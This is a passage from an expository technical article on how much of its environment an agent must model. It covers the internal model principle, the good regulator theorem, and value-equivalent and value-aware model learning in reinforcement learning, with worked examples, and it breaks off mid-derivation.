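# How much of the world an agent must model: value equivalence and decision-sufficient models

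## What would it mean for competence to require a world model?

A world model is anything inside an agent that predicts what follows from its actions. It may be an explicit simulator built by an engineer, or something an observer could recover only by studying the agent's behaviour. Cybernetics, control theory and machine learning have each produced arguments that an agent must contain such a model to act well, but each field also has examples of systems that act well while modelling very little. The useful question is therefore which parts of its environment an agent must model to reach a given standard of performance.

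Definitions of "world model" vary. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) applies the term to any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Zhu adds that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose, much as a weather model ignores most of what happens in the air. For an agent, that purpose is choosing actions, a problem with a standard mathematical formulation.

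### Decisions, values and regret

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the present state is enough to predict the next one, so that earlier history adds nothing. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. (An agent that sees only part of the state has to base its policy on the history of what it has seen and done.)

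The value function $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of future rewards for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. One can compute it with the Bellman operator, which turns any guess $v$ about future value into a better one:

$$(T_\pi v)(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

The operator adds the immediate reward to the discounted value that the guess assigns to the agent's next state, then averages over the possible actions and outcomes. Applying it repeatedly makes any starting guess converge to $v_\pi$, the only function that the operator leaves unchanged. Replacing the average over actions with a maximum gives an operator for finding the best policy instead of evaluating a given one.

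The environment enters the formula through $r$ and $P$, and the formula uses $P$ only to average a value function. Two models can therefore differ considerably and still give the same updates for the policies and functions relevant to a planner. This relation is called value equivalence.

For example, a robot must carry a parcel to a door. It can take a 3-step route that knocks over a vase or a 4-step route that avoids it. It receives a reward of 1 only on arrival, and the discount factor is 0.9. If we start with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly apply the Bellman operator for the short route, the first pass gives a value of 1 to the position one step from the door, the second gives 0.9 to the position two steps away, and the third gives 0.81 to the start. The longer route needs a fourth pass, which gives the start a value of 0.729. Breaking the vase affects neither route's value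 because the reward does not depend on it.

Regret is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible on the same task. If the robot takes the long way round, its regret is 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.081. Regret is often more convenient as a fraction of the best score. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) defines normalised regret as one minus the ratio of achieved to optimal performance, so the long route has a normalised regret of 10%.

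There are two broad ways to build a robot that picks the short route. A model-based agent holds an explicit account of rewards and transitions and plans with it, for instance by running the calculation above. A model-free agent learns values or a policy directly from experience. At the fork, it might store only the values 0.81 and 0.729, or just the instruction "turn left". Each of these robots has zero regret. As Zhu remarks, learning a policy need not involve explicit world modelling, though effective decisions often depend on capturing relevant parts of the environment implicitly. It is hard to say whether the stored "turn left" implicitly contains a model of the house. A different floor plan would have produced a different instruction, but nobody could reconstruct the floor plan from "turn left", and it would not help the robot fetch something from the kitchen.

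### The internal model principle

Control theory has an unusually exact answer to a related question. A controller acts on a plant (the thing under control, such as a heated room) to drive some error to zero, while outside signals disturb the plant or set a moving target. Engineers describe those signals as the output of a separate system, the exosystem, which the controller cannot influence. Each signal is a sum of components, called modes, that grow, hold steady, oscillate or decay.

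Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved that a controller can hold the error at zero despite slight shifts in the plant's parameters only if it uses feedback from the variable it regulates and the feedback loop contains a copy of the dynamics of the outside signals. The copy need only include the modes that do not die away. Isidori and Marconi (2008), in *System Regulation and Design, Geometric and Algebraic Methods*, also give the converse: if the whole loop is stable and has both features, changes in the plant do not disrupt regulation.

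The simplest case fits in a few lines. Let $x$ be the error, say the gap between a room's temperature and its target, and let

$$x'=-ax+u+d.$$

Here $x'$ is the rate of change of $x$, $a>0$ describes how fast the room settles on its own, $u$ is what the controller supplies, and $d$ is a constant disturbance such as a steady draught. The obvious controller pushes back in proportion to the error, $u=-kx$. The equation becomes $x'=-(a+k)x+d$, and the error settles at $d/(a+k)$. With $a=1$, $d=2$ and $k=9$, the error settles at 0.2. Raising $k$ to 19 halves the error, but no finite $k$ removes it.

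Now add an integrator, a memory $z$ that accumulates the error, so that $z'=x$ and $u=-kx-cz$ for some $c>0$. The system can come to rest only when $z'=0$, which means $x=0$. At that point $u$ must exactly cancel $d$, so $cz=d$: the memory has settled on a scaled copy of a disturbance that the controller never measured. To see that the system does come to rest, differentiate the first equation. Since $d$ is constant it drops out, leaving

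$$x''+(a+k)x'+cx=0,$$

whose solutions die away whenever $a+k$ and $c$ are positive. That holds for every stable room, whatever its $a$.

This is a model in a thin but definite sense. The disturbance obeys the law $d'=0$, and the integrator obeys the same law, $z'=0$, once the error is zero. The controller has no information about whether the draught comes from a window or a door, and it doesn't need the value of $a$. If the disturbance were a sine wave, the integrator would fail and the controller would need an oscillator of the same frequency, but it would not need the amplitude or phase in advance. *Output regulation and internal model principle*, a lecture chapter from KTH in Stockholm, models a sine wave with an exosystem that fixes the frequency and leaves the amplitude and phase free. If the disturbance decays, say $d=d_0e^{-bt}$ with $b>0$, proportional control alone brings the error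 to zero and the controller needs no internal model. The chapter gives the general result that when the outside signals tend to zero, the problem reduces to ordinary stabilisation.

Shifts in the plant matter because a controller with no integrator can hit its target exactly only when its settings match the plant. Suppose an engineer wants to hold a room 20 degrees above the outdoor temperature and knows that $a$ is exactly 1. A controller with no integrator can hit the target by supplying the heat that the room loses, plus a proportional correction with $k=9$. If somebody then opens a window and $a$ rises to 1.5, the room settles almost one degree too cold. An integrator would have brought it back to the target. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) writes that error feedback alone needs high gain (a large $k$) to make the error small, while feedback with an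 internal model makes it exactly zero with only moderate gain, even when the parameters change by reasonable amounts.

The principle requires a copy of the outside signal's dynamics, not a model of the plant. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) likewise says that designers use knowledge of the plant to stabilise the loop, but that the necessity result concerns the exosystem, which generates the outside signal. The exosystem may itself be just a modelling convenience. According to *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), Wonham called the environment a "convenient fiction", standing in for the disturbances that the controller has to cancel. The requirement as usually stated can also be too strong. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017), which treats plants with several inputs and outputs, notes that a controller facing only disturbances, with no reference signal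 to track, may need less than the full copy.

Wonham's 2018 note also gives a version for plain sets and functions, without linear equations. It assumes that the whole system ends up in a set of states where tracking is perfect, that nothing outside drives the controller while the system stays there, and that the controller's states over time reveal the state of the exosystem. The controller's own dynamics must then contain a faithful copy of the exosystem's dynamics. This result depends heavily on the last assumption. An online explainer, *The Internal Model Principle*, treats that assumption as a labelling rule under which two outside states count as different only if they lead to different controller behaviour at some point. On that reading, the copy is faithful because the description of the world already leaves out whatever makes no difference to control.

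### The good regulator theorem

A few years earlier, the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970) had made a claim that sounds much broader, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They hoped to turn model-making "from optional to compulsory" and to give brain science a theoretical basis. In their set-up, a system's event $s \in S$ and a regulator's event $r \in R$ jointly determine an outcome $z$. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. $S$ covers the bird and the gun, $R$ covers what happens in the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how spread out its distribution is, reaches its minimum.

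The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator produces events related to the system's events by a mapping $h$ from $S$ to $R$. To prove it, suppose that in some state $s$ an optimal regulator sometimes chooses $r_1$ and sometimes $r_2$, and that these lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability between them to make the outcome distribution more lopsided would lower its entropy, which contradicts optimality. So every response the regulator uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. We can therefore keep just one response per state without changing the outcomes, which makes the response a function of $s$.

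This result is much weaker than the title suggests, because the proof allows $h$ to be constant. Suppose the parcel arrives by the short route whatever the weather and whatever stands in the hallway. A robot that always takes the short route then has an outcome entropy of zero. Its behaviour is a function of the state, as the theorem requires, but that function sends every state to "short route" and so carries no information about the house. A robot that drops every parcel down the stairs also has zero entropy, because the criterion measures only how much the outcome varies, not whether it is good. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, and call those unnecessarily complex.

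Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the theorem assumes a regulator with a perfect view of the system's state, so a device that copied its input to its output would qualify as a model. In Wentworth's revised version, the regulator receives some information early, must store a summary of it, and later receives further information that determines which of many "games" it has to play. It stores as little as it can without giving up optimal play. If the games are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system call for different play in at least one of them, the summary must be a substantive model, equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's state given the early information.

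*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, including simple artificial-life robots that perform tasks with no apparent model. An agent is a good regulator in this sense if some non-empty set of joint agent-and-environment states lies inside the desired region and the system never leaves that set once in it. An observer can then always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that update consistently with its sensory input. However, these beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer describes the agent. The theorem cannot guarantee a rich model because it also covers systems that regulate without one.

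The original result is of little direct use for learned systems. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) credits it as an inspiration but judges its premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings. Nayebi attributes the problem to short horizons, because constant policies can be adequate for immediate control but fail once a task requires coordination over many steps.

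### From control to competence

Results of this kind, which infer something about an agent's internal structure from how well it performs, are now called selection theorems. The term comes from Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021). Wentworth's idea is that evolution, training and market competition select agents for their performance, so a theorem linking performance to structure predicts what these processes will produce. He lists the good regulator theorem as an early, imperfect example. Most of decision theory does not infer structure from performance. It has long been known that an agent *can* act optimally by consulting a model, but a selection theorem has to show that no agent could do as well without one.

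Under the internal model principle, a perfect regulator must model the persistent modes of the outside signal, but not the ones that fade. This suggests that competence in general may require an agent to model only what bears on its decisions. Such a model would be decision-sufficient, meaning that an agent using it could choose as well as one with full information, for a stated set of tasks. An online note, *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, argues for nearly this view. It treats the internal model principle as a special case of modelling only what affects the outcome, and finds no conflict with model-free learning, since a good value function is all an agent needs in an MDP. Nayebi reaches a compatible conclusion in work on selection theorems, which is that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states its goals never test.

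The analogy is loose in several places, though, most seriously in that the principle concerns an error of exactly zero. If any nonzero error is tolerated, a large enough $k$ meets the tolerance in the worked case without an integrator. Competence usually means low regret rather than zero regret, so a useful theorem about agents has to establish how much structure an agent needs to reach a given level of regret, and it has to hold under the kind of approximation that makes the control result fail.

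In the control problem, the task stays fixed while the plant varies, so a controller can't rely on a precomputed answer. Work on agents usually holds the environment fixed and varies the tasks instead. A robot with one delivery to make can just store "turn left". If the same robot must on other days deliver without breaking anything, or bring back the vase, its score starts to depend on whether the vase is intact.

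Finally, the two kinds of model represent different things. An integrator reproduces a signal that the controller cannot influence, so it does not predict the consequences of actions, as a world model used for planning must. Most environments in which anyone would want a capable agent are also nonlinear, and *The Algorithmic Regulator* cautions that for nonlinear systems the guarantees are typically local and an internal model is not always necessary.

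## When are two models equally good for planning?

Two models that give a planner the same Bellman updates throughout will lead it to the same plan, however much they disagree about the world. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this observation into a definition. Take a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$. Two models are value equivalent with respect to $\Pi$ and $\mathcal V$ if

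$$T_\pi v=\tilde T_\pi v\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal V.$$

A model here is a reward function and a table of transition probabilities, and $T_\pi$ and $\tilde T_\pi$ are the two models' Bellman operators for the policy $\pi$. The set $\Pi$ contains the policies that the planner will evaluate. Each function in $\mathcal V$ assigns every state a guess about its future value, which the planner may have to update. A function in $\mathcal V$ need not be the true value function of any policy, because planners usually start from a poor guess and the model must give the correct update for that guess too.

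### A wrong table with the right updates

In an example adapted from Grimm and colleagues, a robot moves between three states, a hall, a kitchen and a study, and receives a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the hall. From the kitchen or the study, any action takes it to the hall. In the hall it can choose action $a$, which leaves it there with probability 0.6 and sends it to the kitchen with probability 0.4, or action $b$, which takes it to the hall, kitchen and study with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

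Now take a second model that is right about everything except where $a$ leads. According to this model, the robot goes to the study with probability 0.4 and never to the kitchen. Let the discount factor be 0.9, and let $v$ be 2 in the hall and 1 in each of the other rooms. For action $a$ in the hall, the true model gives

$$0.6+0.9\,(0.6\times 2+0.4\times 1+0\times 1)=2.04,$$

and the wrong model gives

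$$0.6+0.9\,(0.6\times 2+0\times 1+0.4\times 1)=2.04.$$

In the kitchen and the study, both models give $1+0.9\times 2=2.8$. The models therefore agree on this function for every policy, and would agree on any other function that gives the kitchen and the study the same value.

The updated function also has equal values in those two rooms. A planner that starts from zero everywhere will therefore never produce a function on which the models differ, so it reaches the same answer with both. The hall is worth 7.06 if the robot always chooses $a$ there and 6.10 if it always chooses $b$. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that if Bellman updates never lead out of some set of functions, whatever the policy, then a model that is value equivalent for all policies and for that set gives the same solution as the true model, from any starting guess in the set.

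The equivalence fails if some function gives the kitchen and the study different values. If $v$ is 2 in the hall, 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the study, the true update for $a$ is still 2.04, but the wrong model gives 1.68. Such a function would arise if the robot had a second task that rewarded it for visiting the kitchen.

Value equivalence also depends on the choice of policies. Suppose $\Pi$ contains only the policy that tosses a fair coin between $a$ and $b$. With the original $v$, the update in the hall is 2.04 for $a$ and 1.66 for $b$, which average to 1.85. A model that swaps the effects of the two actions gives the same average, so it is value equivalent for this policy, but a planner that used it to choose between the actions would pick the wrong one.

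The true model belongs to the class of equivalent models because it gives the true updates for every policy and function. Each new policy or function adds equations that the other models must satisfy, so the class can shrink but not grow (Grimm and colleagues also bound its dimension). With all policies and all functions, only the true model is left. In practice, a designer picks from a limited family of models that a machine can store and learn. That family may leave out the true model and may contain no equivalent model. If it contains several, they are equally good for planning with $\Pi$ and $\mathcal V$, and the designer can take whichever is easiest to learn.

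A model's accuracy can therefore be judged only relative to what the model is for. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) requires evaluators to declare the policies, value functions and outcomes against which they judge a model in a "decision contract".

### Two ways to fit a model

The usual way to learn a model is by maximum likelihood, which picks the model that makes the observed transitions most probable. With plenty of data, this amounts to minimising

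$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,\tilde P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ describes how often each state and action occur in the data, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. Grimm and colleagues propose minimising a value-equivalence loss instead:

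$$\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{v\in\mathcal V}\big\|T_\pi v-\tilde T_\pi v\big\|.$$

The learner does not know the true operator $T_\pi$, but it can estimate the update at a state by averaging $r+\gamma v(s')$ over the transitions it has observed from that state under $\pi$. It then adjusts the model until the model's updates match those averages.

The two losses can favor different models when the model is too small to represent the environment. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can then miss a value-equivalent model even when the family contains one. Suppose the robot's model has one adjustable number for each action in the hall, the probability $\theta$ of going to the kitchen, and splits the remainder equally between the hall and the study. Suppose also that some action really leads to the hall with probability 0.4 and to the kitchen with probability 0.6. Maximum likelihood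 matches the frequency of kitchen visits and sets $\theta=0.6$, which leaves only 0.2 for the hall. Setting $\theta=0.2$ instead gives 0.4 for the hall, 0.2 for the kitchen and 0.4 for the study. The kitchen and study probabilities are badly wrong, but the hall probability is exactly right, and it is the only one the planner needs.

No setting of $\theta$ is exact for the original action $a$, because the model cannot give the hall a probability above 0.5. Grimm and colleagues still fit the model, using all policies and a single function that is 1 in the hall and 0 elsewhere. The probabilities below are for the hall, kitchen and study, in that order.

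| Model | Action $a$ | Action $b$ | Action the planner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | $a$ |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | $b$ |
| Value equivalence | 0.5, 0.0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | $a$ |

With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing $b$ gives the robot a normalised regret of about 14%. The model that avoids this mistake is infinitely bad by the maximum-likelihood standard, because it gives zero probability to something that happens 40% of the time. The example assumes that the planner computes expected rewards from the transition table. If the robot had learned separately that $a$ earns 0.6 on average and $b$ earns 0.4, it would also have chosen $a$ with the maximum-likelihood table.

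### Value-aware model learning

The idea of fitting a model to its use is older than the definition. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called the standard log-loss "an overkill" because it ignores the decision problem. Their alternative, value-aware model learning, penalises the model's largest error in the expected value of the next state, taken over all the value functions the planner might use.

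A good maximum-likelihood model keeps this error small. *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (Farahmand, 2018) explains that if no function exceeds $V_{\max}$ in size, the error is at most $V_{\max}\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. But the bound can be very loose. For example, if the planner's functions are all constants, every transition table gives the right expected value, even one with a very large KL divergence.

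Finding the worst function is hard in general, so Farahmand's 2018 paper instead uses the functions that planning produces. In each round, value iteration, the standard method of planning by repeated Bellman updates, requires the model to be accurate only for the current value estimate. The iterative method therefore fits a new model for the current estimate before each update.

Both this method and the value-equivalence loss compare averages, and replacing the averages with single samples can spoil them. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that for a model with random outcomes, the sampled loss includes an extra term equal to the variance of the model's own value predictions. Minimising the loss then favours models with too little randomness. In the three-room house, let $v$ be 1 in the hall and 0 elsewhere,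 and suppose a model says that $a$ keeps the robot in the hall with probability $q$. If we draw one outcome from the model and one from the environment, the expected squared difference in value is the probability that they disagree:

$$q\,(1-0.6)+(1-q)\,0.6=0.6-0.2q.$$

This is smallest at $q=1$ rather than at the correct value, 0.6, so training would produce a model in which $a$ never fails. To correct this, Voelcker and colleagues propose drawing several outcomes from the model, estimating the variance and subtracting it.

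A deterministic model avoids the problem because it predicts a single next state and so has no variance. Voelcker and colleagues prove that such a model can still give the right expected value one step ahead in a random environment, provided that states and values vary continuously. No room in the house has a value of 0.6, but in a continuous space some state between the hall and the kitchen would, and the model could predict that state.

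### Do these models plan better?

The case for value-aware losses assumes that, in practice, a model that predicts better doesn't always give better control. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) found this to be true in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 models of cart-pole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 2,400 of a simulated running robot called half-cheetah. Models with higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to yield more reward, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data covering the whole state space.

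In a further test, they took a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. They found this model by deliberate search, so ordinary training may seldom produce one as bad. In the 2023 survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues trace the weak link between predictive accuracy and good actions to this mismatch of objectives, and sort the proposed remedies into several families.

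Grimm and colleagues tested their remedy in three small environments. In Catch, which has 250 states, a paddle has to intercept a falling ball. Four Rooms is a grid of 68 squares with a reward in one corner, and moves go in the intended direction 90% of the time. Cart-pole has a state made up of five continuous variables. In each environment, they collected a million transitions by acting at random, fitted one model by each method, computed a policy from each model and ran the policy in the real environment. They repeated each experiment 30 times.

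The experiments also limited how much the models could represent. In Catch and Four Rooms, a model had to map each state to a mixture of $k$ categories, each with one fixed distribution over next states. With a small $k$, the model could therefore predict only blends of a few distributions. In cart-pole, the models were neural networks whose layers had a similar restriction.

In one set of experiments, on Catch and Four Rooms, $\mathcal V$ consisted of the true value functions of randomly chosen policies. The value-equivalent models led to better policies than the maximum-likelihood models in every setting, and the advantage was greatest when capacity was most limited. This comparison somewhat favors value equivalence, because computing true value functions requires exact knowledge of the environment, which a learning agent does not have.

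Another set of experiments avoided that problem by using functions that the agent itself could represent. For Catch and Four Rooms, these were indicators of clusters of similar states. For cart-pole, they were five neural networks, randomly re-initialised at every training step. Value equivalence again usually did better, sometimes by a wide margin. The rival cart-pole model was trained to minimise the squared error of its next-state prediction instead of using a likelihood. The results support the claim that a small model's capacity is better used for values, but the tasks were simple and data was abundant.

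Larger systems used this idea before it was defined. The predictron (Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2016) rolls an abstract internal model forward and adds up the rewards it predicts. Training requires only that these totals match the returns in the real environment, so the model's internal states need not resemble anything in that environment. In simulated pool, Silver and colleagues used the predictron to choose among 256 opening shots. Its choices pocketed 27 balls in 50 episodes, compared with 10 for a conventional network of equal depth. That network had no internal model, so the comparison does not show whether fitting a model to values is better than fitting it to observations.

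The network in *Value Prediction Network* (Oh, Singh and Lee, 2017) predicts the reward and future value that follow each available action, and searches several steps ahead. On a navigation task, it coped better with randomness than a planner that predicted future observations. It also beat a standard model-free method on several Atari games. Grimm and colleagues interpret this network and DeepMind's later game-playing program MuZero as applications of value equivalence, though they acknowledge that this interpretation leaves out many details.

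Earlier work, including *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reported that Farahmand's iterative loss was unstable. Voelcker and colleagues later found it stable with a modern network design, and on seven difficult simulated humanoid and dog tasks it did at least as well as a MuZero-style loss. Their variance correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on the dog tasks. However, the iterative loss made little progress on the humanoid tasks until they added a second loss, which trained the model to predict its own internal code for the next state. Early in training the value estimates are poor, so a model fitted only to them has little to learn from. An agent may need to predict more than values while it is learning, even if it needs only values for planning afterwards.

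### Choosing the policies and functions

The main objection to value equivalence is that it seems circular. Before fitting the model, a designer has to know which policies and functions the planner will use, but the planner produces them by using the model. Farahmand's iterative method avoids this problem by refitting the model as planning proceeds. Grimm and colleagues answer that a designer need not list every policy and function, because a small set can stand in for a much larger one.

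If a model gives the correct Bellman updates for each policy of the form "always take this action", it gives the correct updates for all policies. This is because a policy in any state is a weighted mixture of the available actions, and its Bellman update is the same mixture of the updates for those actions. For the robot, it is enough to check the policies "always take $a$" and "always take $b$".

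A similar argument works for functions if the model's rewards are correct. (Otherwise, wrong transitions could cancel out wrong rewards for one function but not for twice that function.) Expected values are linear, so a model that gives the right update for $v_1$ and $v_2$ also gives it for any weighted sum of them. In the three-room house, every function that gives the kitchen and the study equal values is a constant plus a multiple of the function that is 1 in the hall and 0 elsewhere. Every transition table gives a constant the same expected value, so that one function was enough.

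This leaves the question of which functions the small set has to generate. Many agents cannot represent arbitrary value functions and use weighted sums of fixed features,

$$v(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i\,\phi_i(s),$$

where the agent learns the weights $w_i$. A model that is value equivalent for the $d$ features is then value equivalent for every value function the agent can represent. Even the true model would serve this agent no better. If an agent groups the 250 states of Catch into ten clusters, for instance, its features are ten indicator functions, and the model only has to give the right probability of landing in each cluster.

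Neural networks have no such basis. Grimm and colleagues suggest sampling from the functions that the network can represent, as they did for cart-pole, but they offer no guarantee that the sample will cover what the planner needs. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) take a less formal approach for agents built on language models in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*. At each state, the agent lists what it needs to understand about the environment before acting, and the training procedure uses past transitions to build prediction targets relevant to those needs. These targets gave a better learning signal than predicting the next observation.

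The answer from features is sound, but its guarantee depends on what the agent can represent. If the features put broken and intact vases in the same cluster, the model can ignore whether vases are broken without making planning worse, but only because the agent cannot value the two differently. The model can also leave out less as the agent becomes more capable. An agent that can represent any function on the 250 states of Catch needs a basis of 250 functions, and if the model has to be right for all of them and for every action, only the true model qualifies. A weaker condition, called proper value equivalence after *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), ignores the intermediate value estimates and requires only that the models give each policy the same value function.

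## How quickly do added tasks narrow the choice to the true model?

When an agent takes on another task, its planner has more policies to evaluate and more functions to update, so the class of value-equivalent models can shrink but not grow. If the models' rewards are correct, the class shrinks only when a new policy is not a mixture of the existing policies or a new function is not a weighted sum of the existing functions.

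### Counting the freedom that remains

Grimm and colleagues bound the size of the class for a world with finitely many states and actions and known rewards. Suppose $\Pi$ contains $m$ policies that are linearly independent in every state, such as "always take action 1" and "always take action 2", and $\mathcal V$ contains $k$ linearly independent functions. The transition table has $|S|^2|A|$ entries. Each combination of a state, a policy and a function gives one equation, so there are $|S|mk$ equations, and

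$$\dim\le |S|\,\big(|S||A|-mk\big).$$

The dimension is the number of independent ways to change the table without leaving the class.

A world with 10 states and 4 actions has a transition table with 40 rows. Each row holds ten probabilities that sum to 1, so a model has $40\times 9=360$ free numbers. Requiring the model to match the true one on four policies and five functions leaves at most 200 free numbers, and using ten functions instead leaves none. With a single policy, this upper bound never reaches zero, however many functions we add, because one policy constrains the model for only one action, or one mixture of actions, in each state.

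The bound is slightly loose because it leaves out the constraint that each row sums to 1. The last column below includes this constraint. Its values hold when all the true probabilities are positive and, where there are fewer than ten functions, no weighted sum of them is a non-zero constant.

| Policies ($m$) | Functions ($k$) | Bound | Dimensions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 360 | 320 |
| 4 | 5 | 200 | 160 |
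| 4 | 9 | 40 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 300 | 270 |

Once the policies cover all four actions, each new independent function removes 40 dimensions until none are left. In the bottom row, if the one policy is "always take action 1", the model must be right about that action but is unconstrained on the other three, which have 90 free numbers each.

### Matching values instead of updates

Much of this narrowing is unnecessary for planning. Ordinary value equivalence requires the right answer after every single update, but a planner acts on the values it ends up with. *Proper Value Equivalence* therefore defines a weaker, order-$k$ condition, where $k$ now counts updates:

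$$T_\pi^k v=\tilde T_\pi^k v\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal V.$$

$T_\pi^k$ means $k$ applications of the Bellman operator, so ordinary value equivalence has order 1. Suppose that a Bellman update of any function in $\mathcal V$ gives another function in $\mathcal V$. Then a model that matches the true model after two updates also matches it after four, six or any other multiple of two, because the result of each pair of updates is still in $\mathcal V$. In general, value equivalence of order $k$ implies value equivalence of order $K$ whenever $k$ divides $K$. The higher order can also admit models that the lower one excludes.

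For example, a robot with only one available action shuttles between a hall and a kitchen, and earns 1 each time it leaves the hall. The discount factor is 0.9. In a second model the robot never moves, but earns $1/1.9\approx 0.526$ for each step in the hall and $0.9/1.9\approx 0.474$ for each step in the kitchen. After one update the models disagree about the hall: the true model gives $1+0.9\,v(\text{kitchen})$ and the other gives $0.526+0.9\,v(\text{hall})$. After two updates both give $1+0.81\,v(\text{hall})$, and they agree about the kitchen as well. The motionless model therefore has order 2 for every policy and every function, although at order 1 only the true model would survive. (It fails at order 3, which is not a multiple of 2.)

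As $k$ grows, $T_\pi^k v$ approaches the value function $v_\pi$ from any starting function $v$, so the choice of functions stops mattering. The limiting condition, proper value equivalence, requires only that $\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi$ for every policy in $\Pi$. Both models of the shuttling robot assign the hall a value of 5.26 and the kitchen 4.74, so they are properly value equivalent.

An equivalent test needs only one update, which must leave the true $v_\pi$ unchanged when the model's Bellman operator is applied for each policy in $\Pi$. The model therefore has to update only one function correctly per policy, instead of every function for every policy. This is why the class may contain several models even when $\Pi$ contains all policies. If the rewards are known, the model's row of transition probabilities for a state and action must give the right average of the value function of each policy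 that takes that action in that state. If those value functions span the space of all functions, only the true row can do this, but in many worlds they do not. The shuttling robot has just one policy, and the rewards in its model can also be adjusted.

This freedom does not harm planning as long as $\Pi$ contains every policy. The model then gives every policy its true value, so a policy that is best in the model is also best in the world. It is enough for $\Pi$ to contain all the deterministic policies, which choose a single action in each state. A finite MDP always has an optimal policy of this kind, and a policy that randomises is optimal only if each action it might choose is optimal.

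Requiring the right values only for deterministic policies can allow more models. Such a model may give the wrong value to a policy that moves back and forth at random between two states, which no deterministic policy can do. But without more information about the world, we cannot safely drop any deterministic policy from the requirement, since it might be the only optimal one. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are $4^{10}$ deterministic policies, just over a million.

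In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm and co-authors tested these results on a version of the Four Rooms grid with random moves. They trained 120 randomly initialised models at each of several orders from 1 up to the proper limit, and the models differed more from one another as the order rose. In one properly equivalent model, the agent often moved diagonally, which the real grid does not allow, yet every policy kept its true value. When they increasingly restricted how varied a model's rows could be, models fitted to deterministic policies led to better plans than models fitted to all policies, presumably because more models match the deterministic policies alone, which makes it easier for a small model to be one of them.

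### The vase as a superfluous variable

The extra models can be wrong about whole parts of the world. The delivery robot, for example, can take a short route that breaks a vase or a long route that avoids it. Its state is $(x,y)$, where $x$ is the robot's position and $y$ records whether the vase is intact. *Proper Value Equivalence* includes a proposition that if the value of every policy in $\Pi$ depends only on a variable like $x$, the proper class is strictly larger than the order-1 class for all functions.

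The proof constructs one wrong model for each possible value of $y$. Each model moves the robot correctly but sets $y$ to that fixed value after every step. In one model the vase is intact after every step, even if the robot has just knocked it over, and in the other it is broken from the first step on, whichever way the robot went. Both models give the correct values for the short route (0.81) and the long route (0.729). Ordinary value equivalence excludes both because they give the wrong update for a function that is 1 when the vase is broken and 0 otherwise.

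The condition on $\Pi$ can fail even when the reward ignores the vase. For example, a policy that takes the short route but stops for good once the vase breaks is worth 0 in the real house and 0.81 in the model where vases never stay broken. If $\Pi$ contains this policy, the proposition no longer applies and proper value equivalence excludes that model. A designer can leave such policies out here without lowering the best achievable value. The vase affects neither the robot's movements nor its reward, so some policy that ignores the vase is optimal. A task that penalized breakages would make the vase relevant to every route.

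### Adding rewards

Suppose there are $n$ states and $n$ tasks, each with a reward that depends only on the state. Write the rewards as the columns of a matrix $R$, and suppose they form a basis, so that $R$ has an inverse. For a fixed policy $\pi$, let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities between states. The value function for a reward $r$ satisfies $v=r+\gamma P_\pi v$, so the values for all the tasks are the columns of $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$. If a model gives the same values for every task, then

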